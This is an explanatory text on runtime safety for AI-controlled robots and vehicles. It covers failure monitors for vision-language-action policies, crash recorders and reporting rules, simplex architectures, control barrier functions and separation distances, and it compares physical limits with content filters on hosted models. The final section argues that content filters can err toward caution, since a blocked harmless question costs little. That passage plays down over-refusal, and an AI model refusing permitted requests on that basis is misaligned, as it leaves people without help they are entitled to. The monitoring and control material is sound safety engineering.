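The second monitor compares successive action chunks. If a robot carries out 25 of the 50 actions in one chunk and then gets a new chunk, the last 25 actions of the old chunk and the first 25 of the new one cover the same period. A large difference between them means that the model has changed its plan. Since one change can be harmless, the monitor averages the differences over time. The system raises an alarm if either monitor's score exceeds its limit.

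Seligmann and colleagues tested the system on physical robots with π0.5 and a smaller model, X-VLA. They set the limits using 20 successful runs for each model and task. In the table, a missed failure is a failed run without an alarm, and a false alarm is a successful run with one.

| Task | X-VLA: missed failures | X-VLA: false alarms | π0.5: missed failures | π0.5: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
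| Blocks | 48% | 0% | 18% | 14% |
| Drawer | 4% | 7% | 31% | 33% |
| Kitchen | 0% | 14% | 11% | 12% |
| Stack T | 11% | 0% | 34% | 0% |
| Mixer | 8% | 17% | 67% | 0% |

The table omits a sixth task, Cups, because the paper lists identical results for both models, which is probably a copying error. Some of the other percentages come from very few runs. X-VLA's false-alarm rate of 0% at Stack T means little, because it seems to have had only one successful run left after the researchers excluded the 20 used to set the limits.

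Seligmann and colleagues attribute some of the missed failures to the small number of runs used to set the limits, because one unusual success can push a limit too high. The method can also miss a robot that ignores its instruction and confidently does the wrong task, because its features can be normal and its actions consistent. The researchers warn against relying on the system alone for safety around people.

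The monitors need little computing time. On an RTX 5090, they increased π0.5's latency from 77 to 78 ms and X-VLA's from 136 to 139 ms. The increase could be larger on a robot's own computer, which has less capacity to run the monitors alongside the model.

### Checking whether the robot is making progress

Another way to detect failure is to estimate how much of the task remains. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, trained a simple formula to make this estimate from π0.5's features, using only successful runs. Their monitor compares the estimate with the time that has passed:

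score = estimated share remaining − (1 − time passed ÷ usual duration)

If a task usually takes 20 seconds, 25% of it should remain after 15 seconds. If the formula estimates that 60% remains, the score is 0.35. A high score means that the robot is behind schedule.

The researchers tested the monitor on 120 runs with a Franka robot arm, half of which failed. They measured its accuracy as the probability that a randomly chosen moment after a failure gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal moment. Guessing would give 0.5, and the monitor averaged 0.78 across six tasks. Its published score for pouring coffee beans is 0.26, but the six scores average 0.78 only if this one is 0.62, so the paper may have swapped the digits. The researchers say the monitor did poorly on this task, and suggest that spilled beans occupy too little of the image to change the features much.

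In simulation, the monitor detected 19% of failures by halfway through the run and 64% by the end, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Each check took about 0.03 ms, compared with 550 ms for a separate 4-billion-weight model that judged progress from video.

Even a false-alarm rate of 5% can produce mostly false alarms if failures are rare. Suppose a robot does 500 tasks a day and fails at ten. With the simulated rates, it would raise about six correct alarms and 24 or 25 false ones. If each alarm stopped the robot, people would probably soon ignore the alarms. If an alarm only saves a recording, a false one uses some storage and upload time. An operator can therefore use a more sensitive setting for recording than for stopping the machine.

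*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) notes that adding monitors can catch more kinds of failure but can also raise the number of false alarms. Two monitors that each give false alarms in 5% of successful runs could together do so in up to 10%. The paper uses separate monitors for erratic movement and lack of progress, and notes that some failures may fit neither category.

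### How long a fault stays unknown

An operator learns of a fault only after a machine has recorded it, the recording has arrived and someone has reviewed it. Suppose 100 machines work ten hours a day, and each has a certain fault once every 2,000 working hours on average. The fault then occurs somewhere in the fleet every two days on average. If the triggers save one case in four, a machine makes the first recording after eight days on average. The table compares machines that connect every night with machines that connect at random times, on average once every 30 days. It assumes that review takes three days.

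| Stage | Average time if machines connect nightly | Average time if they connect every 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| First occurrence | 2 days | 2 days |
| First saved recording | 8 days | 8 days |
| First recording reaches the operator | 8.5 days | 23 days |
| Someone has reviewed it | 11.5 days | 26 days |

Learning of the fault in the rarely connected fleet takes 23 days rather than 38 because a later recording from another machine may arrive first. Even so, the fault occurs about 13 times before anyone knows of it, compared with six in the other fleet.

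A machine can also lose evidence during long offline periods. A machine with room for eight recordings that saves two a day starts replacing the oldest after four days. If it connects once every 30 days on average, it loses about 88% of its recordings before it can upload them. Designers can reduce the loss by giving serious events priority and keeping a short summary of every deleted recording.

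Review takes time even when the machine has a good connection. Waymo did not find the cause of its school-bus fault until the month after the first known case.

### Event recorders in vehicles

Most new cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed, braking and accelerator position from around the time of a crash. US rules don't require a recorder but set standards for cars that have one. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), the recorder must currently save five seconds of data before a crash, with two readings per second. Under the new standard, it must save 20 seconds with ten readings per second, or 200 readings of each item instead of ten. At 50 kilometres per hour, that covers the last 278 metres before the crash instead of the last 69.

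NHTSA made the change because five seconds was often too short to explain crashes at intersections or cars leaving the road. Manufacturers must build the new recorders into 25% of their recorder-equipped vehicles from September 2028 and all of them from September 2031, with later dates for small manufacturers. Carmakers asked for this delay because a longer recording needs more memory and more backup power, since a crash can cut the power before the car has copied its buffer to permanent memory. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay and argued that the change needs only minor software work and a little extra memory.

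A car's event data recorder saves data when an airbag deploys or when the car measures an impact above a set threshold. A light collision with a cyclist may not reach that threshold. The required data also doesn't include what a driving model detected, so the data can show that a car failed to brake but not why.

Recorders designed for automated driving can fill part of this gap. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises UN guidance from April 2026 on such recorders. Under the guidance, they should record when someone switches the system on or off, when the car leaves its operational design domain and when it starts a fallback response. A collision should also trigger a more detailed recording of the car's movement and sensor data. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN working group on recorders has agreed to make camera images mandatory.

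Under the US Driver Privacy Act of 2015, a vehicle's owner or lessee owns the data in its event recorder. Others generally need that person's consent or a legal exception, such as a court order, to retrieve it. A robotaxi company owns its cars, so injured passengers or pedestrians may depend on the company or the authorities for evidence. After a Hellobike robotaxi hit two people in Zhuzhou, China, in December 2025, police collected evidence from the company and commissioned their own tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu.

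### Reporting crashes to the authorities

NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires certain companies to report crashes that happen while an automated system is in use or within 30 seconds afterwards. The rules are stricter for automated driving at levels 3 to 5 than for level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while an attentive driver supervises.

| Result of the crash | Levels 3 to 5 | Level 2 |
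|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist hit | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Less serious damage, for example over $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

The five days start when the company learns of the crash. Until June 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious cases. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day limit meant companies had to keep staff available at weekends, though the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The agency didn't allow more than five days because valuable information could disappear.

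Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the decision to drop tow-away crashes involving level 2 cars from the reporting program. Reports on these cars were already incomplete because most are privately owned and many can't send detailed crash data automatically, so the manufacturer may never learn of a crash unless the owner reports it. A company with better telemetry can therefore report more crashes even if its cars are safer.

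NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold the software version, the description of the crash and whether the car was in its operational design domain (the conditions it was meant to handle). Companies also don't have to report how far their cars drive, so outsiders can't compare crash rates from the reports alone.

The order covers only crashes, so it doesn't require reports of cars that pass a school bus or enter a closed lane without hitting anything. New UN rules require broader reporting. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must continuously monitor and report how their vehicles perform after deployment.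 Depending on how authorities apply this duty, they could get evidence of dangerous driving before it causes a crash.

### Recording in homes and workplaces

Continuous recording is especially intrusive in homes and workplaces. A household robot's cameras can capture children, medicines, letters and guests who never agreed to be recorded. A factory robot's log can show when workers arrived and how fast they worked, so an employer could use a log kept for safety to discipline them. Car recorders hold simpler data, but one anonymous commenter to NHTSA still called for limits on third-party access, strong data security and clear information for owners.

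Manufacturers can meet much of this objection by keeping recordings on the machine and deleting them soon afterwards unless a trigger occurs. But every false alarm then saves a private scene. A home robot that does 100 tasks a day and raises a false alarm on 5% of them would save about five such recordings daily. The manufacturer can ask the owner to approve each upload, though guests still have no say.

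Software can also blur faces or remove images before an upload. Blurring can hide useful evidence, such as the direction in which a worker was looking when a robot arm moved. The software could instead upload only the monitors' scores. From these, the manufacturer could learn that alarms had doubled after an update, without receiving any pictures from people's homes. To find the cause, it would still need recordings from volunteers or its own test sites.

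Keeping all logs local gives the owner the most control, but the manufacturer may miss a fault that occurs once in each of 50 homes. After an injury, the person who controls the log may also have a reason to delete it. An IEEE group has proposed encrypted keys for car recorders, which would prevent tampering but let the owner and anyone with legal authority read the data. Household robots could use the same method.

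For most household robots, storing recordings locally and uploading scores seems a reasonable compromise. The case for collecting more data is stronger for robotaxis, because they can kill people outside the car who never chose to use them and have no access to the log.

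## Limits built into the machine

Engineers can build limits into a machine that its AI model can't override, such as a maximum speed near people or an area the machine may not leave. They usually put such a limit in a small component separate from the model, because a few formulas are much easier to check than billions of weights. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, such components reduced robot arms' collisions by 58% to 89%. However, limits on speed or distance can't stop a robot from doing harm with movements they permit.

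### Why the limit needs its own component

A limit that must work without a network needs its sensor, computer and brakes inside the machine or wired directly to it. If a distant server calculated when to brake, the limit would stop working during a network failure.

Developers can train the model to keep the machine at a distance from people. But training can't guarantee this in situations unlike the training data, and later retraining or compression may weaken the behaviour. A safety filter, a simple component between the model and the motors, can block or replace the model's commands, and it works the same way whatever caused the model's mistake.

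Verifying a component means showing that it meets its specification in every case, including cases nobody has tried. Suppose a filter uses the machine's speed and its distance to an obstacle to determine whether to brake. With 500 possible speeds and 1,000 possible distances, a computer can check all 500,000 combinations in seconds. A model that takes in one small colour image, 224 pixels wide and high, receives about 150,000 numbers, each with 256 possible values. The number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits, so testing can cover only a tiny fraction of the images.

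A separate filter also makes updates easier. Developers have to retest a model's behaviour after each change, but a proof that the filter limits the speed doesn't depend on the model's weights. To keep relying on that proof, they only need to check that the update hasn't changed the filter or its settings, or slowed the filter by taking up time on a shared processor.

### The simplex architecture

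The simplex architecture pairs two controllers. The advanced controller does the normal work and could be a neural network, but nobody can fully verify it. The baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have verified it. It only has to keep the machine safe, for instance by braking. A decision module monitors the machine and switches to the baseline controller when needed to keep it safe. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) notes that such methods become more important as controllers use machine learning.

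The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines this condition with two sets of states. A state is admissible if the machine is within all its safety limits. A state is recoverable if the baseline controller can keep the machine within those limits from then on.

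Suppose a delivery robot drives towards the edge of a loading dock at 2 metres per second and can slow by 2 metres per second each second. It needs 1 metre to stop. At 0.8 metres from the edge, its state is still admissible, because it hasn't fallen, but it is no longer recoverable.

Switching at 1 metre would also be too late if the decision module checks only ten times a second. The robot travels 0.2 metres between checks, so the module has to switch at 1.2 metres. If the model could accelerate the robot at 2 metres per second squared between checks, the robot would reach 2.2 metres per second and the module would have to switch at 1.42 metres. Designers calculate this margin from the fastest change the machine can make.

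A baseline controller may steer the machine out of danger instead of stopping it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller performs a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original simplex design protects only against faults in the advanced controller. The machine stays safe only if the baseline controller and the decision module run correctly. If all three share one computer, a crash can disable them together, which is a reason to run the safety functions on separate hardware with its own power supply.

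The later paper *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the original design's advance verification of the baseline controller with checks during operation, so both controllers can be neural networks. In a case study with groups of F-16 aircraft, the networks occasionally output unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions. The checks and the description of how the aircraft move still have to be correct.

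In the traditional design, the baseline controller stays in charge permanently once it takes over, so a single alarm can end the machine's useful work. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adds a way to return control to a neural network and to retrain the network after it outputs an unsafe command. The paper's examples include an artificial pancreas and a ground vehicle that avoids obstacles. Retraining during use can prevent repeated alarms, but earlier test results then no longer describe the current network.

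### The braking rule

A safety filter can work more gradually than a switch and reduce the model's commanded speed only as far as necessary. Suppose a robot drives towards a stationary obstacle at speed v. Its reaction time T runs from the sensor reading to the moment the brakes take effect. In that time the robot travels v × T. It then slows down by a each second, so it needs v/a seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is v/2, which makes the braking distance v/2 × v/a, or v²/(2a). The filter therefore allows a speed only if

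v × T + v²/(2a) < d

where d is the distance to the obstacle. Solving for v gives the speed limit:

v < √(a²T² + 2ad) − aT

The table shows this limit for three robots. The first reacts in 0.2 seconds and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared, the second reacts more slowly, and the third is on a slippery floor.

| Distance to the obstacle | T = 0.2 s, a = 2 m/s² | T = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s² | T = 0.2 s, a = 1 m/s² |
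|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2.46 m/s | 2.00 m/s | 1.81 m/s |
| 1 m | 1.64 m/s | 1.24 m/s | 1.23 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1.07 m/s | 0.73 m/s | 0.82 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.35 m/s | 0.18 m/s | 0.29 m/s |

Suppose the model commands 2 metres per second when the first robot is 1 metre from a wall. The robot would travel 0.4 metres before it started braking and another 1 metre while braking, or 1.4 metres in total. The filter therefore lowers the command to 1.6 metres per second, at which the robot needs 0.96 metres to stop. If the model commands 1 metre per second, the filter changes nothing.

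The filter has to assume the longest possible reaction time and the weakest possible braking. A heavy load, worn brakes or a wet floor can reduce the deceleration, a. In the table's slippery-floor example, a filter that assumed a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared would allow a speed of 1.6 metres per second at a distance of 1 metre, but the robot would need 1.6 metres to stop.

### Control barrier functions

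Control barrier functions apply the same idea to machines with many moving parts and several obstacles. Engineers choose a function h that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the boundary of safety. In a simple form of the method, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. Suppose h is the gap between a robot's hand and a glass, and α is 10 per second. With 10 centimetres left, the gap may shrink by at most 1 metre per second. With 1 centimetre left, it may shrink by at most 0.1 metres per second, and with nothing left it may not shrink at all. A machine that starts on the safe side of the boundary therefore stays there, as long as it can carry out the filter's commands.

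This example assumes that the hand can change speed instantly. For a machine that needs time to brake, engineers can build the braking rule into the function:

h = d − v × T − v²/(2a)

During full braking, the distance d and the braking distance v²/(2a) both shrink by v each second, while the reaction distance shrinks by aT. The function h therefore rises by aT each second. Full braking always satisfies the condition, so the filter always has at least one command it can permit.

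Usually many commands are permitted, and the filter calculates the one closest to the model's. Suppose the model commands the hand to move forward at 0.5 metres per second and sideways at 0.2, with the glass 3 centimetres straight ahead. With α at 10 per second, the filter cuts the forward speed to 0.3 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares the drawbacks of filters and simplex systems. Filters can cause chattering, in which commands switch back and forth rapidly. A simplex system lets the advanced controller work only inside the region that engineers have certified as recoverable, so a cautious estimate of that region makes the machine less useful. The paper's simplex system chooses between several backup controllers and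 calculates the region to suit the current situation. It kept a mobile robot safe when the researchers introduced faults.

### Keeping factory robots away from people

Factories use a related rule, called speed and separation monitoring, for robots that work near people without a fence. Sensors track how close a person is, and the robot slows down or stops before it can reach them. The rule comes from the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, most of which ISO (2025) moved into the second edition of ISO 10218-2, the standard for industrial robot applications. That edition has a binding annex on the separation distance.

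Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring*, give the formula from the specification:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_p is the protective separation distance, the smallest permitted distance between the person and the robot's moving parts. The table defines the other terms and gives two worked examples. In both, the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second, which the specification assumes if nobody measures the person's speed. The robot moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second and needs 0.3 seconds to stop once its brakes take effect. The last three values are assumptions for illustration.

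| Term | Meaning | Reaction time 100 ms | Reaction time 200 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops | 0.64 m | 0.80 m |
| S_r | How far the robot moves while it reacts | 0.10 m | 0.20 m |
| S_s | How far the robot moves while it stops | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| C | How far part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.13 m | 0.13 m |
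| Z_d | Possible error in the person's measured position | 0.05 m | 0.05 m |
| Z_r | Possible error in the robot's measured position | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| S_p | Total | 1.07 m | 1.33 m |

Another 100 ms of reaction time adds 0.26 metres to the safe distance, because the person and the robot both keep moving. *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* uses a version of the formula that multiplies the reaction time by the sum of their speeds, which gives (1.6 + 1.0) m/s × 0.1 s = 0.26 m.

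The robot can also keep the old distance and move more slowly. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) derives the highest safe speed from the current distance. In the example, if the robot has the longer reaction time and stays 1.07 metres away, it may move at 0.72 metres per second instead of 1.0.

Reaction time includes everything between the person's movement and the robot's response. *A Multisensory Edge-Cloud Platform for Opportunistic Radio Sensing in Cobot Environments* (2021) counts the time an edge server or data centre needs to detect the worker. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* adds that the calculation must use worst-case computing times and allow for hardware faults.

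Published examples can give shorter distances than a real installation would need. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates a distance of 0.236 metres for the UR10e robot arm moving at 5 metres per second. The figure leaves out C and Z_d, and its reaction time of 4 ms covers only two cycles of the robot's controller. It also assumes that the arm stops within 5 centimetres in 0.1 seconds, but an arm that slowed down evenly would travel 25 centimetres in that time. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes a robot with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a stopping time of 0.43 seconds, which requires 0.85 metres for the person's movement alone.

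Stopping time is harder to determine for walking robots. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) explains that a humanoid's stopping time depends on its balancing software and its position in its stride. The study could therefore give only a distance based on the slowest stop it measured, and it does not claim that this distance is certified. The robot can also walk towards the sensor that guards its area, so the distance must account for the robot's speed as well as the person's.

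The formula is also limited by its assumed walking speed. A worker running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds the first robot needs to react and stop, which is 0.56 metres more than the formula allows for.

A large separation distance slows production. Many sensors can't distinguish a person from an automated cart, so the robot slows down for both. Himmelsbach and colleagues propose allowing a shorter distance for carts by using thermal cameras, which could detect people up to 4 metres away. The filter's safety would then depend on classifying people correctly as well as on keeping the right distance. But clothing and protective gear hide body heat, and if the camera misclassified a person as a cart, the robot would come too close.

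### Emergency stops, watchdogs, force limits and geofences

Other limits cover cases where the distance to a person is unknown, irrelevant or already zero. The table lists what each limit needs and how it can fail.

| Limit | What it needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | A person who notices the danger and can reach the button; a circuit that works without the model | Nobody is nearby, or the person reacts too late; the button doesn't stop a connected machine |
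| Watchdog timer | A clock that keeps running if the main computer crashes; a safe response | Commands arrive on time but are wrong |
| Force limit | Accurate force or motor-current sensors; the right settings for the tool and load | A sharp tool injures at a low force; the robot keeps pressing on a trapped hand |
| Geofence | The machine's position, a current map and room to stop | The position is wrong or missing; the map is out of date |

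An emergency stop depends on how quickly a person reacts. If someone takes 1.5 seconds to notice a problem and press the button, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels 1.5 metres before it starts to brake. The ISO standard treats emergency stops separately from protective stops, which a safety device such as a light barrier can trigger automatically. It also has a clause on the emergency stop's span of control, or which machines one button stops. If the button stops a robot arm but not the conveyor belt that feeds it, someone can still get caught in the belt.

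A watchdog timer counts down and triggers a safe response at zero unless the main program keeps resetting it. Suppose a controller sends a command every 20 ms and resets a 50 ms watchdog each time. One missed command does not trigger the watchdog, but if the program freezes, a robot moving at 1 metre per second travels at most 5 centimetres before the watchdog begins to stop it.

A watchdog can't detect a wrong command that arrives on time. If a camera keeps delivering the same image, the model may still produce actions at the normal rate. To detect a frozen camera, engineers can number the images and let the main program reset the watchdog only if the number has changed, though this won't detect a dirty lens.

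Force limits allow contact as long as it is gentle enough. Part of the protection takes effect before contact, because a moving arm transfers energy when it hits someone. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* describes how to turn a permitted force into a speed limit. If the body behaves like a spring with stiffness k, reaching the highest permitted force F takes an energy of F²/(2k). The energy of the impact is ½μv², where μ combines the moving mass of the robot, m_r, with that of the body part, m_h. Setting the two energies equal gives:

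v = F/√(μk), with μ = m_r × m_h/(m_r + m_h)

Suppose the permitted force is 150 newtons, the stiffness is 30,000 newtons per metre, and the masses are 10 kilograms for the robot and 3 kilograms for a person's arm. The robot may then move at up to 0.57 metres per second.

The calculation depends on where the robot hits and what it is carrying. *Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) notes that the speed limit varies with the robot's mass and shape and the permitted force and pressure. A screwdriver concentrates the force that a padded hand would spread over a large area. ISO therefore avoids the term "collaborative robot" and says that only a whole application can count as collaborative. The standard also assumes that the people near the robot are working adults, so its limits don't automatically suit a home with small children.

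A geofence is a boundary on a map that a machine may not cross, or an area it may not enter. Waymo's map restrictions for its robotaxis on freeways and flood-prone roads worked this way. The machine has to start braking before it reaches the boundary, and the braking rule gives the distance it needs. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second, reacts in 0.5 seconds and slows by 3 metres per second each second needs 45 metres to stop. If its measured position can be wrong by 5 metres, it should start braking 50 metres from the boundary.

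A machine can check a geofence without a connection if it stores the map and can determine its own position. But the stored map won't include an area that the authorities closed after the last download. A drone that loses its position can't tell which side of the boundary it is on, so it also needs a planned response for that case. Landing may be safer than flying on, but the drone could come down inside the prohibited area.

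### Safety filters on robots controlled by VLA models

Researchers began to combine control barrier functions with vision-language-action models in 2025. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called AEGIS and presents it as the first of its kind. Before the robot moves, a model that interprets images and text identifies the obstacle most likely to cause a collision. Other software locates the obstacle and encloses it in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere. The filter then keeps a second ellipsoid, around the robot's hand, away from the first. Each calculation took 0.36 ms on a workstation.

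To test the filter, the researchers created SafeLIBERO, a set of 32 simulated scenes in which household objects stand near the robot's target or in its path. The robot, controlled by π0.5, attempted a task 50 times in each scene. Three later studies used these scenes or adapted them:

- Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, added moving obstacles and a filter called KNOWS, which updates the obstacles' positions at every control step.
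- Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, protected the whole arm and any object it was holding, and not just the hand.
- Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, protected the hand, wrist and forearm and followed the obstacle with a simple image-tracking method that runs on a laptop processor.

The table shows the share of attempts with a collision and the share in which the robot completed its task. The figures for Park and colleagues are averages across their task sets. The studies define a collision differently, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

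| Test | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Park and colleagues, still obstacles | 82.3% | 27.4% | 56.4% | 69.3% |
| Park and colleagues, moving obstacles | 76.3% | 26.9% | 69.4% | 69.1% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, still obstacles | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
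| Agarwal and Raghunathan, still obstacles | 83.4% | 27.0% | 60.0% | 60.3% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, mostly moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal and Raghunathan, physical arm | 11 of 16 | 3 of 16 | 13 of 16 | 11 of 16 |

Collisions fall sharply in every row. Two other groups repeated the test of the first filter, AEGIS, and got results close to the original figure. Collisions occurred in 27% of attempts in the study by Wilkinson and colleagues and in 31% in Agarwal and Raghunathan's.

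Filters can raise task success by preventing collisions, since a robot that knocks over an obstacle may hide its target or block its own path. But in the longest tasks that Hu and colleagues tested, success fell from 54% to 46% with a filter. The filter sometimes pushed the arm into positions rare in the model's training data, such as unusually high ones, and the model then failed to return to the task. In one of Wilkinson and colleagues' task sets, success fell from 50% to 39%, partly because the model kept trying to pick up an object that the filter kept it from touching.

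Wilkinson and colleagues compared their own filter with AEGIS and found that fewer collisions can mean fewer completed tasks. With their filter, the robot had a third as many collisions as with AEGIS, but it completed 56% of tasks, compared with 68%. It succeeded without any collision in similar shares of attempts, 52% with their filter and 54% with AEGIS.

Evidence from physical robots is still thin. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's 32 trials, the difference between 3 and 11 contacts would arise by chance only about 1% of the time if the filter had no effect. The difference between 11 and 13 completed tasks is too small to interpret. Wilkinson and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a Franka arm that twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way, but they did not report the arm's collision rate.

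### Why the filters still allowed collisions

According to Agarwal and Raghunathan, control barrier functions provide a mathematical guarantee only if the obstacle stays still, the system has the obstacle's exact shape and position, the robot starts in a safe state, and a safe command always exists. Their own system doesn't meet these conditions, so they treat its reduction in collisions as an experimental result, not a guarantee.

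Errors in sensing explain many of the remaining collisions. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the collisions in their study to software that chose the wrong obstacle, located it inaccurately or underestimated its size. In one of Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests, the system guarded the wrong object throughout 6 of 624 attempts. Wilkinson and colleagues note that even perfect simulated sensors can't protect against an obstacle they never detect, or against a held object that slips in the robot's grip.

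Old information is another cause. Park and colleagues compared KNOWS with a simple filter that recorded one obstacle's exact position at the start and never updated it. With still obstacles, collisions occurred in 21% of attempts with the simple filter and 27% with KNOWS. With moving obstacles, the simple filter reduced collisions only slightly, to 71% of attempts from 76% without a filter. In a test with still obstacles, Agarwal and Raghunathan found that a filter lost almost three-quarters of its benefit when the obstacle was 5 centimetres from its recorded position.

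More detailed sensing can take longer to process, so the machine acts on older information. Wilkinson and colleagues needed 262 ms to update a map of the whole workspace at a resolution of 1 centimetre. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 42 centimetres in that time. The researchers therefore used a coarse map for most of the workspace and a fine one near the task. This cut the update time to 8.5 ms, in which the same person would walk just over 1 centimetre.

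A filter also protects only the parts of the robot that it covers. AEGIS and KNOWS cover only the hand, so the elbow can still hit something. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with still obstacles, covering the wrist and forearm as well reduced collisions from 31% to 25%. Wilkinson and colleagues' filter allowed collisions in 23% of attempts when it did not cover the object in the robot's hand, and in 9% when it did.

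Designers must also choose what happens when no safe command exists. KNOWS stops the arm, while Agarwal and Raghunathan's software carries out the model's original command and records the event. That is acceptable in an experiment, but near people it would defeat the filter's purpose.

KNOWS depends more on the model than the other filters do. It uses the model's internal calculations to find the object the robot is reaching for, and treats everything else as an obstacle. This takes less than 1 ms and avoids blocking the robot from its target. But if the model directs the robot to the wrong object, the filter may stop protecting that object.

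Some researchers train a neural network to act as the filter. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes one that follows limits written in ordinary language. It reduced collisions, but the collision rate stayed high in two of the tasks, grabbing and wiping, when the filter had to work from camera images. Such a filter can cover rules that are hard to express as distances, but it is about as hard to verify as the model it supervises, so it loses the main advantage of a small component.

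None of these filters is close to what factories expect from a safety function. The two strictest common ratings, PL e and SIL 3, allow less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours of operation. A robot that did 60 tasks an hour and had a collision in 8.8% of them would have about five collisions an hour. The comparison is harsh because SafeLIBERO has obstacles in the robot's way by design, and most of its collisions would only knock over a box or a bottle. Still, a factory that used such a robot near people would also need certified sensors and stops that don't rely on the filter.

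### What a physical limit can't prevent

A safety filter receives distances, speeds and forces, but no information about what a movement is for. An arm that puts the wrong medicine into a cup stays within every limit on speed, force and distance. So does a delivery robot that carries a stolen parcel, or a drone that films someone's bedroom from a permitted area. Engineers can prohibit particular objects, places or tools, but they have to anticipate each one, and the machine has to recognise it correctly.

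The same movement can also be helpful or harmful depending on context. Pushing a person is dangerous beside a staircase, but it may save them from a falling load. A simple filter would block both pushes, while one that distinguished them would need to interpret the scene, which would make it larger and harder to verify.

Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine and the situation, though many limits assume it is. A stopped car can block a fast road, as happened in the Wuhan outage. A humanoid that loses motor power mid-stride can fall on someone. A robot arm that stops while pressing a person's hand against a table keeps the hand trapped, so it needs a way to release its grip or let a person push it back.

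A strict limit can also lead people to take unsafe shortcuts. If a robot stops every time someone walks past, workers under time pressure may start to reach in quickly between its movements. A smaller safety margin that causes fewer unnecessary stops can therefore be safer in practice than a larger one, provided it still covers the worst case.

### Comparison with content filters

A content filter on a hosted model, such as Anthropic's classifier for Claude Fable 5, can sometimes detect a harmful purpose, but physical limits can't. The table compares the two kinds of limit.

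| | Physical limit on a machine | Content filter on a hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Distance, speed, force or position | The meaning of a request or an answer |
| How engineers can check it | By proof or complete testing, if the component is simple | By testing on examples |
| What it depends on | Sensors, brakes and correct settings | The provider's servers and a network connection |
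| Result of a missed danger | Possible injury within a fraction of a second | A harmful answer, which a person or another program still has to act on |
| Result of a false alarm | An unnecessary stop, which can itself be dangerous | An unanswered question |
| How quickly it can change | After an update reaches the machine | Almost immediately, for all users |

A false alarm from a content filter usually does less harm than one from a moving machine's safety system. If the filter blocks a harmless question, the user can rephrase it or ask someone else, but a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may cause a crash behind it. Providers can therefore set a content filter to err on the side of caution, while designers of a moving machine have to weigh the danger of acting against the danger of stopping.

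Content filters can use more context, such as a user's earlier requests, but they classify meaning statistically. Anthropic reports a success rate of more than 99% against the technique that its classifier was built to stop. That would be excellent for a content filter, but a failure rate just under 1% would be unacceptable for a brake that has to work thousands of times a day.

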